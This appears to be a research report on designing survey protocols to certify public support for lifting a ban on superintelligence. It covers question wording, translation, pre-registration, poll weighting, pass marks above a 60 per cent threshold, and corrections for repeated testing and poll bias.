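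The question about the European Union took longer to settle. In 2013 a bill proposed asking whether people thought the United Kingdom should be a member. According to New Statesman (2013), the Commission's research found a few people who did not know that the country already was a member. Adding "remain" would clear up the confusion, but some voters thought a yes/no question that mentioned only remaining was biased. The Commission therefore offered Parliament two alternatives, one answered with yes or no and the other with "remain" or "leave".

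The government's 2015 bill used the yes/no version, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?" The Commission tested it again through research with voters and comments from likely campaigners. Wired-Gov's *Electoral Commission recommends change to EU Referendum question* (2015) reports that on 1 September 2015 the Commission advised Parliament to add "or leave the European Union" and to replace the yes and no answers. The government accepted this advice.

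*EU referendum should not be "Yes/No" question* (Law Society of Scotland, 2015) reports that the Electoral Commission did not think the yes/no question was significantly leading, but worried that people would see it as biased and doubt the legitimacy of the result. A certifier should also avoid wording that people would see as biased, because the losing side will examine the wording closely.

Interviews are good at revealing confusion, but they cannot measure by how many percentage points a phrase changes the result, because a couple of hundred participants are too few and do not represent the public. Pollsters can measure this, and Number Cruncher's *UK EU referendum* mentions two that compared the original wording with alternatives. For superintelligence, the certifier could interview people first, rewrite the question, and then run a large split-ballot experiment on any phrase still in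 dispute.

### When the word changes its meaning

Even a well-tested question can stop measuring what it was meant to measure if its words change meaning. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order applies the new name to everything US law already defines as AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, including film recommendations and spam filters.

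The government now uses the term for ordinary things. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* advertises "SI literacy" for schoolchildren and a Presidential SI Challenge they can enter. A parent who has helped with an entry might think of that competition when a pollster asks about superintelligence.

Suppose 55 per cent of people would support building superintelligence in the Statement's sense, and 75 per cent would support developing ordinary AI. If a quarter of respondents took the question to be about ordinary AI, measured support would be 0.75 × 55 + 0.25 × 75 = 60 per cent. The result would appear to meet a 60 per cent threshold even though nobody had changed their mind.

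The change of name could also lower support. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California has ordered state agencies to keep using that term. The new term could become a sign of party loyalty, and some Democrats might reject "superintelligence" because they associate it with Trump. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) cites polling that put his approval on AI at 30 per cent.

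The new meaning has not spread far yet. In October, Americans in all 50 states searched Google more often for "artificial intelligence" than for Trump's term, "super intelligence", and some federal web pages use both. But Trump's order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). A law that made lifting a ban depend on support for "superintelligence" would need its own definition, because a court might otherwise apply the government's.

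The simplest protection is to describe the technology without naming it. The meaning of a description can also drift, because people's idea of what AI can do changes as AI improves, but it should drift more slowly than the meaning of a name that a president can reassign. The certifier could also ask people afterwards whether the AI they had in mind was already available. If the share saying yes rises sharply from one year to the next, the meaning of the question has probably changed.

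### Running old and new wording side by side

A standing survey sometimes has to change its question. If it switched everyone to the new wording at once, nobody could tell a change in opinion from a change in wording. To separate the two, the survey can give half the sample the old version and half the new one for several rounds. YouGov did this on a small scale when it kept its original pause question as one of its three versions.

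With 1,000 people answering each version and support around 60 per cent, two standard errors on the difference are about 4.4 points. Pooling three rounds reduces that to about 2.5. If the new wording consistently produced 3 points more support, the certifier could allow for that when comparing new results with old ones. The protocol should specify which version counts during the overlap, because otherwise each side will quote the one it prefers.

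An overlap measures the difference between two wordings only while both are in use. If "superintelligence" had already started to mean something else, the comparison would not show what people understood by it a year earlier, so the overlap would have to start before the change. There may be little warning. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) covered Trump's proposal on 23 September, six days before he signed the order.

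A certifier should therefore ask two versions of the question from the start, one that uses the word "superintelligence" and one that only describes it. The descriptive version should decide the result. A growing gap between the two would suggest that the word's meaning was changing. The General Social Survey has asked both of its welfare questions for decades, so running two versions is practical.

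### Asking in other languages

The renaming applies to American government English, so "superintelligence" could change meaning in the United States while its German or Chinese equivalent stayed the same. The gap between countries' survey results might then grow without any change in opinion. Even if no meanings change, a cross-national survey has to make sure people in different countries are answering the same question.

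Survey organisations usually begin with a master questionnaire in English. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg, uses one that marks where each country needs its own text, such as the country's name. The researchers registered the numbered questions in advance and randomised the order of the main topics.

In the European Social Survey, two translators independently translate the English questionnaire, then meet a reviewer to compare their versions and settle on one. A senior team member settles any disagreements. The team then tries the questionnaire on a small group of people and records the reasons for its choices.

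In back-translation, an older check, a second translator turns the text back into English. This catches serious mistakes, but a clumsy word-for-word translation can easily pass because it returns to English almost unchanged. "Public buy-in" would be particularly risky, since a literal translation might suggest buying shares. A better check is to randomly assign bilingual people to one language or the other and compare their answers, though bilingual people may not be typical of either country.

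Repeating an existing translated question avoids some of this work. GovAI reused a Eurobarometer question on whether AI needs careful management, so it could compare European opinion in 2017 and 2023. Overall agreement rose by almost 4 points to 92 per cent, while the share who totally agreed rose from 53 to 68 per cent. Most of this change was visible only because the answer scale separated strong from mild agreement.

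### A draft question

The following question is only an illustration. It assumes that a ban is in force and that scientists have reached a consensus.

> The law now bans everyone from building AI that would do far better than any human at almost every kind of mental work. Most scientists who study this kind of AI have concluded that people can build it safely and keep control of it, but some disagree. Should the ban stay, or should it end so that companies and governments with a licence may build this kind of AI?
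>
> *Answers:* The ban should stay. The ban should end. I do not have a view.

| Phrase | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "The law now bans everyone" | Some people will not know about the ban, just as some British voters did not know that their country was in the EU. |
| "far better than any human being at almost every kind of mental work" | This puts the Statement's definition in everyday words and avoids "superintelligence". |
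| "Most scientists … but some disagree" | People should not have to guess whether scientists think it is safe. A consensus also leaves room for dissent, and hiding that would be misleading. |
| "Should the ban stay, or should it end" | The question names both outcomes, as "remain" and "leave" did. |
| "companies and governments with a licence" | People need to know what would replace the ban. If the law would not require licences, the phrase has to go. |
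| "I do not have a view" | People without an opinion can say so, and they do not count as supporters. |

The pollster should ask the question before any other about AI, show the first two answers in random order, and then ask how strongly people feel.

The sentence about scientists is likely to be the most controversial part. Campaigners for the ban could say that it pushes people towards ending the ban, and developers could say that "some disagree" makes a small minority look important. Before adopting the sentence, the certifier should test the question with and without it on several thousand people.

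The certifier should also test a version that asks whether the government should "allow" this kind of AI, since Roper's experiment suggests that fewer people would agree to allow it than to end a ban on it. If support were clearly above the threshold in one version and clearly below it in the other, the certifier would have no good reason to trust the higher figure. The safest conclusion would be that public opinion was not yet firm enough to certify.

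## What would pre-registration prevent, and what would it leave open?

Testing several wordings of a question produces several results, and anyone who has seen them all can choose the one they like best. Pre-registration removes that choice by having pollsters commit publicly to a question and a method before they collect any answers. The question can still be unfair, though, and researchers who pre-register often depart from their plans without saying so.

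### From drug trials to psychology

Medical researchers set up the first study registries in the 1960s to help them recruit patients for trials. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) recount in *Registered reports* that the purpose changed from the mid-1980s, when researchers began to worry that trials that found no effect were going unpublished. In 2000 the US National Library of Medicine began requiring medical researchers to register their methods in advance. Among studies of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, 57 per cent of those published before then reported a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would rarely produce), compared with 8 per cent of those published afterwards. Trials may have changed in other ways too, so registration need not explain the whole fall.

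The *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published experiments on psychic powers, adopted a form of pre-registration before mainstream psychology did. In 1976 it began encouraging researchers to submit their designs before collecting data, so that the editors could accept or reject a study without knowing its results. It also published ordinary papers, and Wiseman and colleagues compared the two groups. In the ordinary papers, 28.4 per cent of statistical tests were significant, against 8.4 per cent in the papers accepted in advance. If psychic powers do not exist, about 5 per cent of tests should be significant by chance, so the papers accepted in advance came much closer to the expected rate. But researchers chose which route to take, and the more careful ones may have preferred the stricter route.

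Mainstream psychology took up pre-registration after 2011, when a leading journal published nine experiments that seemed to support psychic ability. Critics of the paper's methods noticed that much of their own field had the same faults.

### How a registration works

The Open Science Framework, run by a US charity called the Center for Open Science, is the most widely known registry in the social sciences. According to the center's *OSF Registries Improve Transparency and Rigor of Research*, a researcher answers the questions in a template and uploads any files, and the service stores them in a time-stamped record that nobody can alter. The researcher can make the record public immediately or keep it private for up to four years.

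Private registration would be dangerous in a certification, because a sponsor could register five plans, run all five polls and reveal only the plan whose poll had gone well. The protocol therefore has to be public before fieldwork starts. The secret tests for catching AI agents are a sensible exception. The certifier could register those privately and open the record after the interviews, which would prove that nobody had changed the tests.

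The registry also has money problems. The Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing* announced a plan to stop researchers, from 16 November 2026, from creating new project pages, which they use to store and share files. Keeping the full service would cost $4 million to $5 million a year, which the Center does not expect to raise. Pre-registration will continue, and the Center intends to keep public records available indefinitely. But the ban could outlast the registry, so a certifier should also deposit each protocol somewhere like a national library.

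Registered reports go further than registration alone. The psychologist Chris Chambers proposed the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2012, and more than 100 journals had adopted it by the end of 2018. A publisher's guidelines, *Registered Reports*, describe two stages. Reviewers first assess the proposed study, and if they approve it, the journal accepts the paper in principle. The researchers then collect the data and submit the complete paper, and the reviewers check whether the study followed the plan. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) explain that the aim is to judge the process without knowing the outcome.

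A certifier could copy this almost exactly by approving the protocol, committing to publish the result whatever it was, and checking compliance before declaring anything.

### What it would stop in polling

Suppose that 57 per cent of the public supports superintelligence and a poll passes if its estimate reaches a threshold of 60 per cent. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people would pass by luck about 3 per cent of the time. A sponsor who ran five such polls and hid the failures would have about a 14 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to publish, and about a 45 per cent chance with 20 polls. If every poll had to be in a public registry before it began, anyone could count the polls whose results were never published.

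Pollsters can get a similar advantage from a single poll by watching the results as they arrive. Suppose a pollster checked after 500 interviews, stopped if support was at 60 per cent or more, and otherwise carried on to 1,000. The chance of passing would rise from 3 to about 10 per cent. Researchers call this optional stopping, and publishing the sample size in advance prevents it.

Pre-registration can also prevent unfair suspicion. In October 2016 a reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog complained that NBC News and The Wall Street Journal had published a poll after only two days and 447 interviews, when Hillary Clinton was 14 points ahead. The reader said their previous polls had run for at least four days. After a third day of interviews, her lead was 10 points. In *Trump +1 in Florida*, Gelman (2016) strongly doubted that the pollsters had stopped because they liked the number,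 and thought they had wanted to publish quickly. If they had announced a stopping date beforehand, the reader would have had no reason to suspect them.

Choosing among wordings is harder to detect, because readers usually see only the version that the pollster published. *Underreporting in political science survey experiments* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2015) compared papers with the questionnaires behind them, which an American research programme makes public. Thirty per cent of the papers reported fewer experimental conditions than the researchers had used, and about 60 per cent reported fewer outcomes. About 80 per cent left out at least one condition or outcome. Some researchers may only have been short of space, but a reader of the papers alone would not have known that anything was missing.

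### Five results from the same interviews

Pollsters also choose how to weight the responses after fieldwork. In September 2016 The New York Times and Siena College polled 867 likely voters in Florida and found Hillary Clinton one point ahead of Donald Trump. The newspaper then gave the raw data to four other teams and asked each to estimate the result. Its *How four pollsters, and The Upshot, interpreted 867 poll responses* (2016) describes what they did.

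| Team | Result | Who counted as a likely voter | Main adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin | Clinton +3 | People who said they were "almost certain" to vote | Census-based estimate of registered voters |
| Ruffini | Clinton +1 | Estimated from past voting | Voter records, including party registration |
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton +4 | Everyone except the 7% who said they were unlikely to vote | Voter records, including party registration |
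| Corbett-Davies, Gelman and Rothschild | Trump +1 | Estimated from past voting | Statistical model of how each voter would choose |
| The New York Times and Siena College | Clinton +1 | Similar to Ruffini | Similar to Ruffini |

Sampling error cannot explain any of these differences, because every team had the same interviews. The New York Times considered all the teams' decisions sensible. Gelman attributes his team's result mainly to adjusting for party registration, since the sample contained more registered Democrats than he expected. That cannot be the whole explanation, because two other teams also adjusted for it. The teams that relied on past voting tended to get better results for Trump, who won Florida by about one point.

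Gelman also points out that the spread is smaller than it looks, because the lead changes by two points when one voter in 100 switches from one candidate to the other. The five results have a standard deviation of about 2 points on the lead, which is about 1 point on either candidate's share. A certifier would be measuring a share, so the relevant figure is about 1 point, which is small but could still decide a close result.

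In *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions*, the political scientist Josh Clinton (2024) weighted a national poll from October 2024 in several ways. When he matched it to the age, sex, race, education and region of 2020 voters, Kamala Harris led by 9 points. When he also matched it to Gallup's figures for how many Americans identify with each party, her lead fell to 0.9 points. With Pew's figures, it was 3.9. Harris's share of the vote therefore varied by about four points depending on choices he considers defensible.

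A poll about superintelligence should be easier to weight than either of these. Election pollsters have to guess who will vote, whereas a certifier would probably want the views of all adults, whose numbers and characteristics the census records. The weight given to each party would still matter, though. If the parties were 22 points apart, as AP-NORC found on the pace of AI, shifting 5 per cent of the sample from one party to the other would change the result by 1.1 points.

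Pollsters who get an unusual result may also choose weights that bring it closer to everyone else's to avoid embarrassment, which is called herding. The article's author admits that he would have dreaded publishing a 10-point lead for Clinton. A pollster might also dread being the first to find a majority in favour of superintelligence. If the pollster had already published its weighting method, it would have to publish the unusual result too.

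### How well pre-registration has worked

Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 randomly chosen psychology papers that tested hypotheses in the usual way. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96 per cent of the time, so many failures must have gone unpublished or been turned into successes during the analysis. However, researchers might also choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of, which may explain some of the gap.

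Registration without review seems to do much less. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and their co-authors examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Pre-registered trials overall showed no less p-hacking than the rest, but those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less. The evidence from psychology is mixed. Researchers who matched pre-registered psychology studies with unregistered ones on similar topics did not find a lower share of positive results in the pre-registered studies.

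Researchers do not always follow their pre-registered plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined the first papers to earn a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. It started with 38 plans but set 11 aside because it was unclear which version was final or because the plan left out something basic, such as the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each had at least one departure that the researchers had not fully disclosed, most often in the analysis or in the rules for excluding people. A later paper, *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, found that 28 per cent of the papers it checked had either followed the plan or disclosed every departure.

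Many of these changes were minor. In one study, the researchers planned to test 80 children but recruited 81 by mistake and disclosed the error. A protocol for measuring public support for superintelligence has to allow for such slips. Otherwise, the losing side could overturn a sound result over one extra interview.

Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, found similar problems in political science and economics. They read 195 plans registered between 2011 and 2016, 93 of which had led to a public paper. More than a third of those papers failed to report at least one of the main hypotheses in the plan. Fourteen papers used a different statistical model from the one registered, and only one mentioned the change. Many plans were also too vague to follow. Only a quarter covered missing data, and 8 per cent covered outliers, extreme values that can distort an average.

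All this evidence comes from academic studies, which typically involve more decisions than a poll that reports one percentage. Pollsters might therefore find it easier to keep to a plan, but they would be under more pressure to depart from it if billions of dollars depended on the result.

### An early AI survey

A survey on AI used pre-registration as early as 2018. YouGov carried it out for GovAI between 6 and 14 June that year, polling 2,000 American adults, and found 31 per cent support for developing machines more capable than the median human. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), who report the survey in *Artificial Intelligence*, registered their analysis on the Open Science Framework.

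The researchers do not mention registering the question wording or how YouGov would find respondents, and they used weights that YouGov supplied. They also describe pre-registration as specifying the analysis before analysing the data, which would allow a researcher to register a plan after fieldwork. That may be good enough for a study that its authors call "more suggestive than conclusive", but a certifier would need the plan to be registered before the first interview.

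Some of their choices would also be unsuitable for certification. When calculating averages, they gave "don't know" answers the average score. This is a common way to handle missing answers, but it would count people without a view as partial supporters. They also tested three versions of a statement that AI, robots, or both need careful management, found no detectable difference, and combined the answers when comparing Americans with Europeans. This did no harm because 82 per cent agreed, but if support were near a threshold, a pollster could combine the versions or keep them apart, whichever gave the better number.

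Zhang and Dafoe also didn't set a threshold, since they were only describing opinion. They call the 31 per cent result "weak support" in their summary and "mixed support" in a later heading. If a ban depended on the result, developers and campaigners would argue over which label was right.

More recently, researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Gothenburg pre-registered the questions for their 2026 study of AI governance. A certification protocol would have to combine the two approaches and cover much that neither required.

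### What a certification protocol would have to fix

The protocol should settle every decision that somebody could otherwise make after seeing the answers.

| Field | What to fix before fieldwork |
|---|---|
| Population | Who counts as the public, for example all adults living in the country, including those without internet access |
| Sampling frame | The list from which the pollster draws people, such as home addresses, and whom it misses |
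| Recruitment | How often to contact people who do not reply, what to pay them, and whether they answer online, by phone or in person |
| Sample size | The number of interviews, the last day of fieldwork, and a ban on looking at results before then |
| Questionnaire | The full wording, answer options and translations, everything that comes before the main question, and which version decides |
| Exclusions | When to remove careless respondents, duplicates and suspected AI agents |
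| Weighting | The characteristics to match, the source of the population figures, and the largest weight that one person can have |
| Missing answers | How to count refusals, unfinished interviews and people without a view |
| Result | One main estimate, the formula for its margin of error, and the decision rule |
| Publication | The date, what to release, and who may see the result early |
| Deviations | Which changes are acceptable, who approves them, and what would make the survey void |
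| Records | Where to keep the protocol, the computer code and the anonymised data |

Ofosu and Posner judged whether a plan was specific enough by considering whether two programmers, given the same plan, could each prepare the data without asking questions and get the same answer. A certifier could actually run this test by giving two programmers the protocol and data from a pilot survey. If their estimates differed, the protocol would need more work.

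No protocol can anticipate every problem. A serious AI accident might happen halfway through fieldwork, or a contractor might lose a week of interviews. Research groups sometimes adopt standing rules for cases that their plans do not cover, though only 3 per cent of the plans that Ofosu and Posner read referred to any. A certifier could add a second safeguard by hiding the answers to the superintelligence question until all other decisions were final. The statisticians would remove suspect respondents, calculate the weights and deal with any surprises without seeing those answers. They could still make mistakes, but they could not easily tailor their decisions to favour one side.

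The power to declare a survey void needs the same protection. If officials could use it after seeing the result, they could keep finding faults in surveys they disliked.

### What a registered protocol would leave open

Pre-registration does not fix a biased question or a biased sample. The Eurobarometer's two statements on regulating AI would have been just as lopsided if the European Commission had published them a year in advance. Facebook's vaccination survey would still have overestimated uptake by 17 points if every detail had been pre-registered, though registration would have shown that nobody chose the error on purpose.

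A sponsor can also pick a favorable wording before it registers anything. It could privately test ten wordings and register a poll using only the one that drew the most support. The registration would still be accurate. The certifier could ask for a list of all earlier tests, but could hardly prove that the list was complete. It would be safer to give the sponsor no say in the wording.

Publishing the protocol early would also tell campaigners the exact question and interview dates, and they could fill those weeks with advertisements that repeated the question's phrases. The certifier could reduce this risk by announcing only a period of several months and putting the exact dates in a sealed registration. The question would be harder to keep secret without losing the benefit of public scrutiny.

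A plan also has little effect unless somebody compares it with the study as carried out. Ofosu and Posner surveyed researchers who might use such plans, and 39 per cent said a journal's reviewers had mentioned their plan at least once. Reviewers are usually unpaid, and checking a plan line by line is tedious. Only 38 per cent of the researchers had ever searched a registry to see whether other studies on a topic had gone unpublished. When Ofosu and Posner asked researchers with private plans to share them, 58 per cent were willing.

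The losing side in a dispute over superintelligence would have a strong reason to check the result, but it could do so only if it had the data and the code, and it would look for faults that helped its own case. The certifier should therefore pay an independent team to reproduce the result from the raw answers and list every departure from the protocol, and should publish that list with the result.

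## What result would meet the threshold, and how often should it be tested?

An independent team can confirm that a pollster followed its protocol, but the protocol must also define a passing result. Suppose a law set the threshold for strong public support at 60 per cent of adults. (Scottish nationalists have discussed the same figure as a test for calling a second independence referendum.) Because a poll gives only an estimate, the certifier needs a pass mark above the threshold. How far above depends on the survey's size, how often the certifier repeats it and how far the polls might all err in the same direction.

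### From threshold to pass mark

The standard error is √(*d* × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *d* is the design effect, *p* is the share in favour and *n* is the number of interviews. With 2,500 interviews, a design effect of 1.5 and support of 60 per cent, the standard error is √(1.5 × 0.6 × 0.4/2,500) = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

A reasonable rule is to certify support only if the lower one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound exceeds the threshold. The certifier finds this bound by subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the poll's estimate. The bound is one-sided because an underestimate cannot cause a false certification. With a threshold of 60 per cent and a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, the poll must show 60 + 1.645 × 1.2, or about 62 per cent. If true support were exactly 60 per cent, the poll would exceed that mark by chance one time in 20.

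The rule will also sometimes fail to detect genuine support. The poll would pass only half the time if 62 per cent of the public were in favour, about 80 per cent of the time if 63 per cent were, and about 96 per cent of the time if 64 per cent were.

Reducing the risk of passing by luck from one in 20 to one in 1,000 would raise the pass mark by less than two points, to 63.7 per cent. Alternatively, a survey of 10,000 people would have a standard error of 0.6 points and could pass at 61 per cent.

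The test becomes much harder to pass if the law requires 60 per cent support in several places at once. Suppose the European Union required 60 per cent in each of its 27 member states and interviewed 1,000 people in each. The pass mark in each country would be about 63 per cent. If true support were 65 per cent in every country, each would have about an 85 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that all 27 passed would be about 1 per cent. The EU as a whole would almost certainly pass a single test.

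### How wrong real polls are

All these figures assume that chance is the only source of error. Election polls can be used to test this assumption, because they can be compared with the actual vote. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 American polls with the results of 608 state-level elections between 1998 and 2014. It used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, to limit the effect of voters changing their minds. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most of the published margins of error implied.

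| Type of election | Typical error | Error expected from simple random sampling | Results inside the 95% range | Average bias shared by polls of the same election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% | 2.1 points |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% | 2.3 points |
| President, by state | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% | 1.2 points |

The last column matters most to a certifier, because averaging polls cannot remove an error they share. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated unbiased polls with twice the normal variance, and the averages of these polls were still closer to the election results than the averages of real polls. They concluded that polls of the same election tend to share an error. Pollsters miss similar groups of people and make similar assumptions about who will vote.

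If a certifier doubled the standard error to 2.4 points to reflect this record, the poll would have to show about 64 per cent. That is slightly cautious, because the doubling is relative to margins that mostly ignore weighting, and the original 1.2 points already include it. Doubling the standard error for a simple random sample, 0.98 points, would give a pass mark of about 63.2 per cent.

Doubling is also a poor rule for surveys of other sizes. A reader commenting on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post about the paper, objected that bias does not shrink as a sample grows. Gelman, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that treating the factor of two as a general principle would be "problematic".

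It is better to measure bias and chance error separately, then combine them as √(*s*² + *b*²), where *s* is the standard error and *b* the typical size of the bias. With 2,500 interviews and a typical bias of 2 points, the total is √(1.2² + 2²) = 2.3 points and the pass mark is about 63.8 per cent, so doubling the standard error is about right for a survey of this size. With 10,000 interviews, doubling would lower the pass mark to 62 per cent, but the combined formula would lower it only to 63.4.

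Polls about superintelligence might be more accurate than election polls, since pollsters don't have to predict who will vote. Pew Research Center's *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us* also suggests that bias affects answers about issues less. Pew reweighted its 2020 surveys to show Joe Biden leading Donald Trump by 12 points, rather than his real margin of 4.4. Across 48 questions on issues such as immigration and health care, the answers changed by less than one point on average and by 3 points at most. Many people disagree with their party on particular issues, so a sample with too many Democrats does not overstate support for each Democratic policy by the same amount.

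But Pew assumed that the Trump voters in its panel were typical of all Trump voters. If people refuse surveys because they distrust technology, correcting the sample's party balance will not make up for their missing views. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also think that misunderstood questions cause less error in election polls than in other surveys, and superintelligence is easier to misunderstand than a choice between two candidates.

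Pew Research Center has compared poll results with high-quality federal surveys on more than 20 subjects, including employment and military service, and found that national polls came within a few points on average. People can report these facts about their lives without having to imagine a new technology, so a bias of 2 or 3 points on superintelligence seems quite possible even in a good survey.

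### The cost of asking again

A ban that lasted for years would probably lead to many tests, and developers who wanted it lifted could keep requesting them until one passed by chance. If true support stayed at exactly 60 per cent, each test with a pass mark of 62 per cent would have a 5 per cent chance of passing. Over twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false certification would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent.

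The risk of passing by chance falls quickly as true support drops below the threshold. If true support is 59 per cent, the chance of passing at least one of twelve tests is about 8 per cent. At 58 per cent, it is below 1 per cent. A chance result could therefore lift a ban when support was slightly below the threshold, but would hardly ever do so when most people were opposed.

Requiring two passes in a row lowers the chance of false certification over twelve tests to about 2.6 per cent. Any two consecutive tests have only a 0.25 per cent chance of both passing by luck, and the series contains eleven such pairs. The total is slightly less than eleven times 0.25 per cent because the pairs overlap.

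Requiring two passes in a row would delay certification. If true support were 63 per cent, each test would have about an 80 per cent chance of passing, and it would take 2.8 tests on average to get two passes in a row, compared with 1.25 to get one. That would add about nine months with a test every six months, or about three years with a test every two years.

This protection disappears if the polls share a bias. Suppose true support is 60 per cent but every poll overstates it by 3 points. The polls will centre on 63 per cent, and each will have about an 80 per cent chance of passing the 62 per cent mark. The chance that the first two both pass is 64 per cent, and two passes in a row are almost certain somewhere in a series of twelve. Repeating the survey cannot reveal the bias, because accurate polls of a population with 63 per cent support would give the same results.

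A larger sample makes a biased poll more likely to pass when it shouldn't. With 10,000 interviews and the lower pass mark of 61 per cent, a poll that overstated support by 3 points would pass more than 99 per cent of the time.

The bias can last for years. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, found that American polls overestimated Democrats relative to Republicans in three presidential election years running, by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. These errors are in the gap between the parties, so the error in each party's share was about half as large. But in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, the average error was close to zero. A certifier who checked its polls in 2018 and found no bias would have been wrong to expect none in 2020.

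### Dividing the permitted error

Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a drug trial's results before the trial ends. They set the total risk of a false positive in advance and divide it among the planned checks.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares several ways to do this for a trial with five checks. Pocock's method uses a significance level of about 1.6 per cent at every check. Peto's uses 0.1 per cent for the first four and 5 per cent for the last. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a very strict level and gradually relaxes it to about 4 per cent at the last check.

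A certifier could not copy these numbers, because each check in a drug trial includes the patients from earlier checks, whereas each certification survey would question new people. For independent surveys, the simplest method is to divide 5 per cent by the number of tests. With twelve tests, each could have a 0.42 per cent chance of passing by luck, which would set the pass mark at 63.2 per cent and keep the chance of any false certification just under 5 per cent.

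This requires someone to decide the number of tests in advance, which is awkward for a ban with no end date. Statisticians developed error spending for a similar problem in trials. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* describes how researchers split a total false-positive risk of 5 per cent into parts and use one part at each check. A certifier could use half of the remaining risk at each survey, so 2.5 per cent on the first, 1.25 on the second and so on. The total would never exceed 5 per cent however long the ban lasted, but the pass mark would keep rising, from about 62.4 per cent in the first survey to 64.7 in the tenth. A fresh allowance of 5 per cent every ten years would probably be easier to defend in public.

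Another approach uses confidence sequences, which are ranges updated as data arrive, with a set chance, say 95 per cent, that every one contains the true value. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a version for counts, which would suit survey answers. A pollster could use it to check results during fieldwork without gaining an unfair chance of passing. It would be less useful for combining surveys from different years, because it estimates a fixed quantity and public support changes.

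### Pooling different polls

Dividing the error addresses only chance error. Using polls from several firms can also reduce the bias particular to each firm, known as a house effect. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman combined five series of polls from the 2004 Australian election, corrected them for house effects and estimated support for every day of the campaign. His estimates were less biased and more precise than those from any single poll.

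A certifier would gain less from pooling different firms' polls than an election forecaster does. Election results show which firm was right, but there would be no comparable check on polls about superintelligence while the ban lasted.

Suppose that each firm's own error, from chance and its house effect together, is typically 2 points, and that all the firms also share a bias of 2 points. The typical error of an average of *k* firms is then √(2²/*k* + 2²). That is 2.8 points for one firm, 2.2 for four and still 2.0 for a hundred, so most of the reduction in error comes from the first few firms.

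Combining different survey modes, such as online and face-to-face, probably helps more than adding another firm that uses the same mode. But no mode guarantees accurate results. Pasek and colleagues found that most of the major choices pollsters made in 2024, including how they contacted people, had little relationship to the accuracy of their polls.

Pooling may also be getting less useful. A commenter on *Survey Statistics* described new work on 6,375 polls of US Senate elections between 1990 and 2022, which found that errors were becoming smaller but more uniform. When polls share an error, their close agreement makes their average look more reliable than it is.

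### A margin for bias

The remaining remedy is to assume that the polls overstate support and subtract a fixed number of points. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues similarly suggest that pollsters could build the average errors of past elections into their margins of error. *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (Selb, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from American two-party races to elections with several parties and applies it to 5,240 German polls, so certifiers in other countries could estimate their own margins.

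A margin of 3 points seems reasonable for a good probability survey. It is larger than the average bias in any of the three types of American election and equal to the largest change in Pew's simulation, but smaller than the 4-point error in the Axios–Ipsos vaccination survey, the most accurate of the three that Bradley and colleagues checked. A certifier who relied on an opt-in panel would need a larger margin, and a margin large enough to be safe might be too large to be useful.

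The table compares five rules for a single survey of 2,500 people with a design effect of 1.5.

| Rule | Pass mark | Chance of passing if support is 60% | Same, if polls read 3 points high | Chance of passing if support is 65% and polls are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate above 60% | 60% | 50% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Lower 95% bound above 60% | 62% | 5% | 80% | Over 99% |
| Permitted error divided among twelve tests | 63.2% | 0.4% | 44% | 94% |
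| Standard error doubled | 64% | Under 0.1% | 21% | About 80% |
| Lower 95% bound, plus a 3-point margin for bias | 65% | Under 0.1% | 5% | About 50% |

A certifier could combine the remedies. If two firms each interviewed 2,500 people and the certifier averaged their results, the standard error would fall to about 0.85 points. Dividing 5 per cent among twelve tests and adding a 3-point margin for bias would then give a pass mark of about 65.2 per cent. Pooling the two samples roughly offsets the effect of dividing the 5 per cent, so nearly all of the increase over the basic rule comes from the margin for bias.

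Developers could fairly complain that a 60 per cent threshold had become a 65 per cent one. If the polls were accurate, the certifier would be demanding five points more support than the law seemed to require. The law should therefore state both the threshold and the poll result needed to meet it, so that legislators know what they are voting for. If they wanted a poll result of 60 per cent to be enough, they would have to set the threshold at about 55 per cent.

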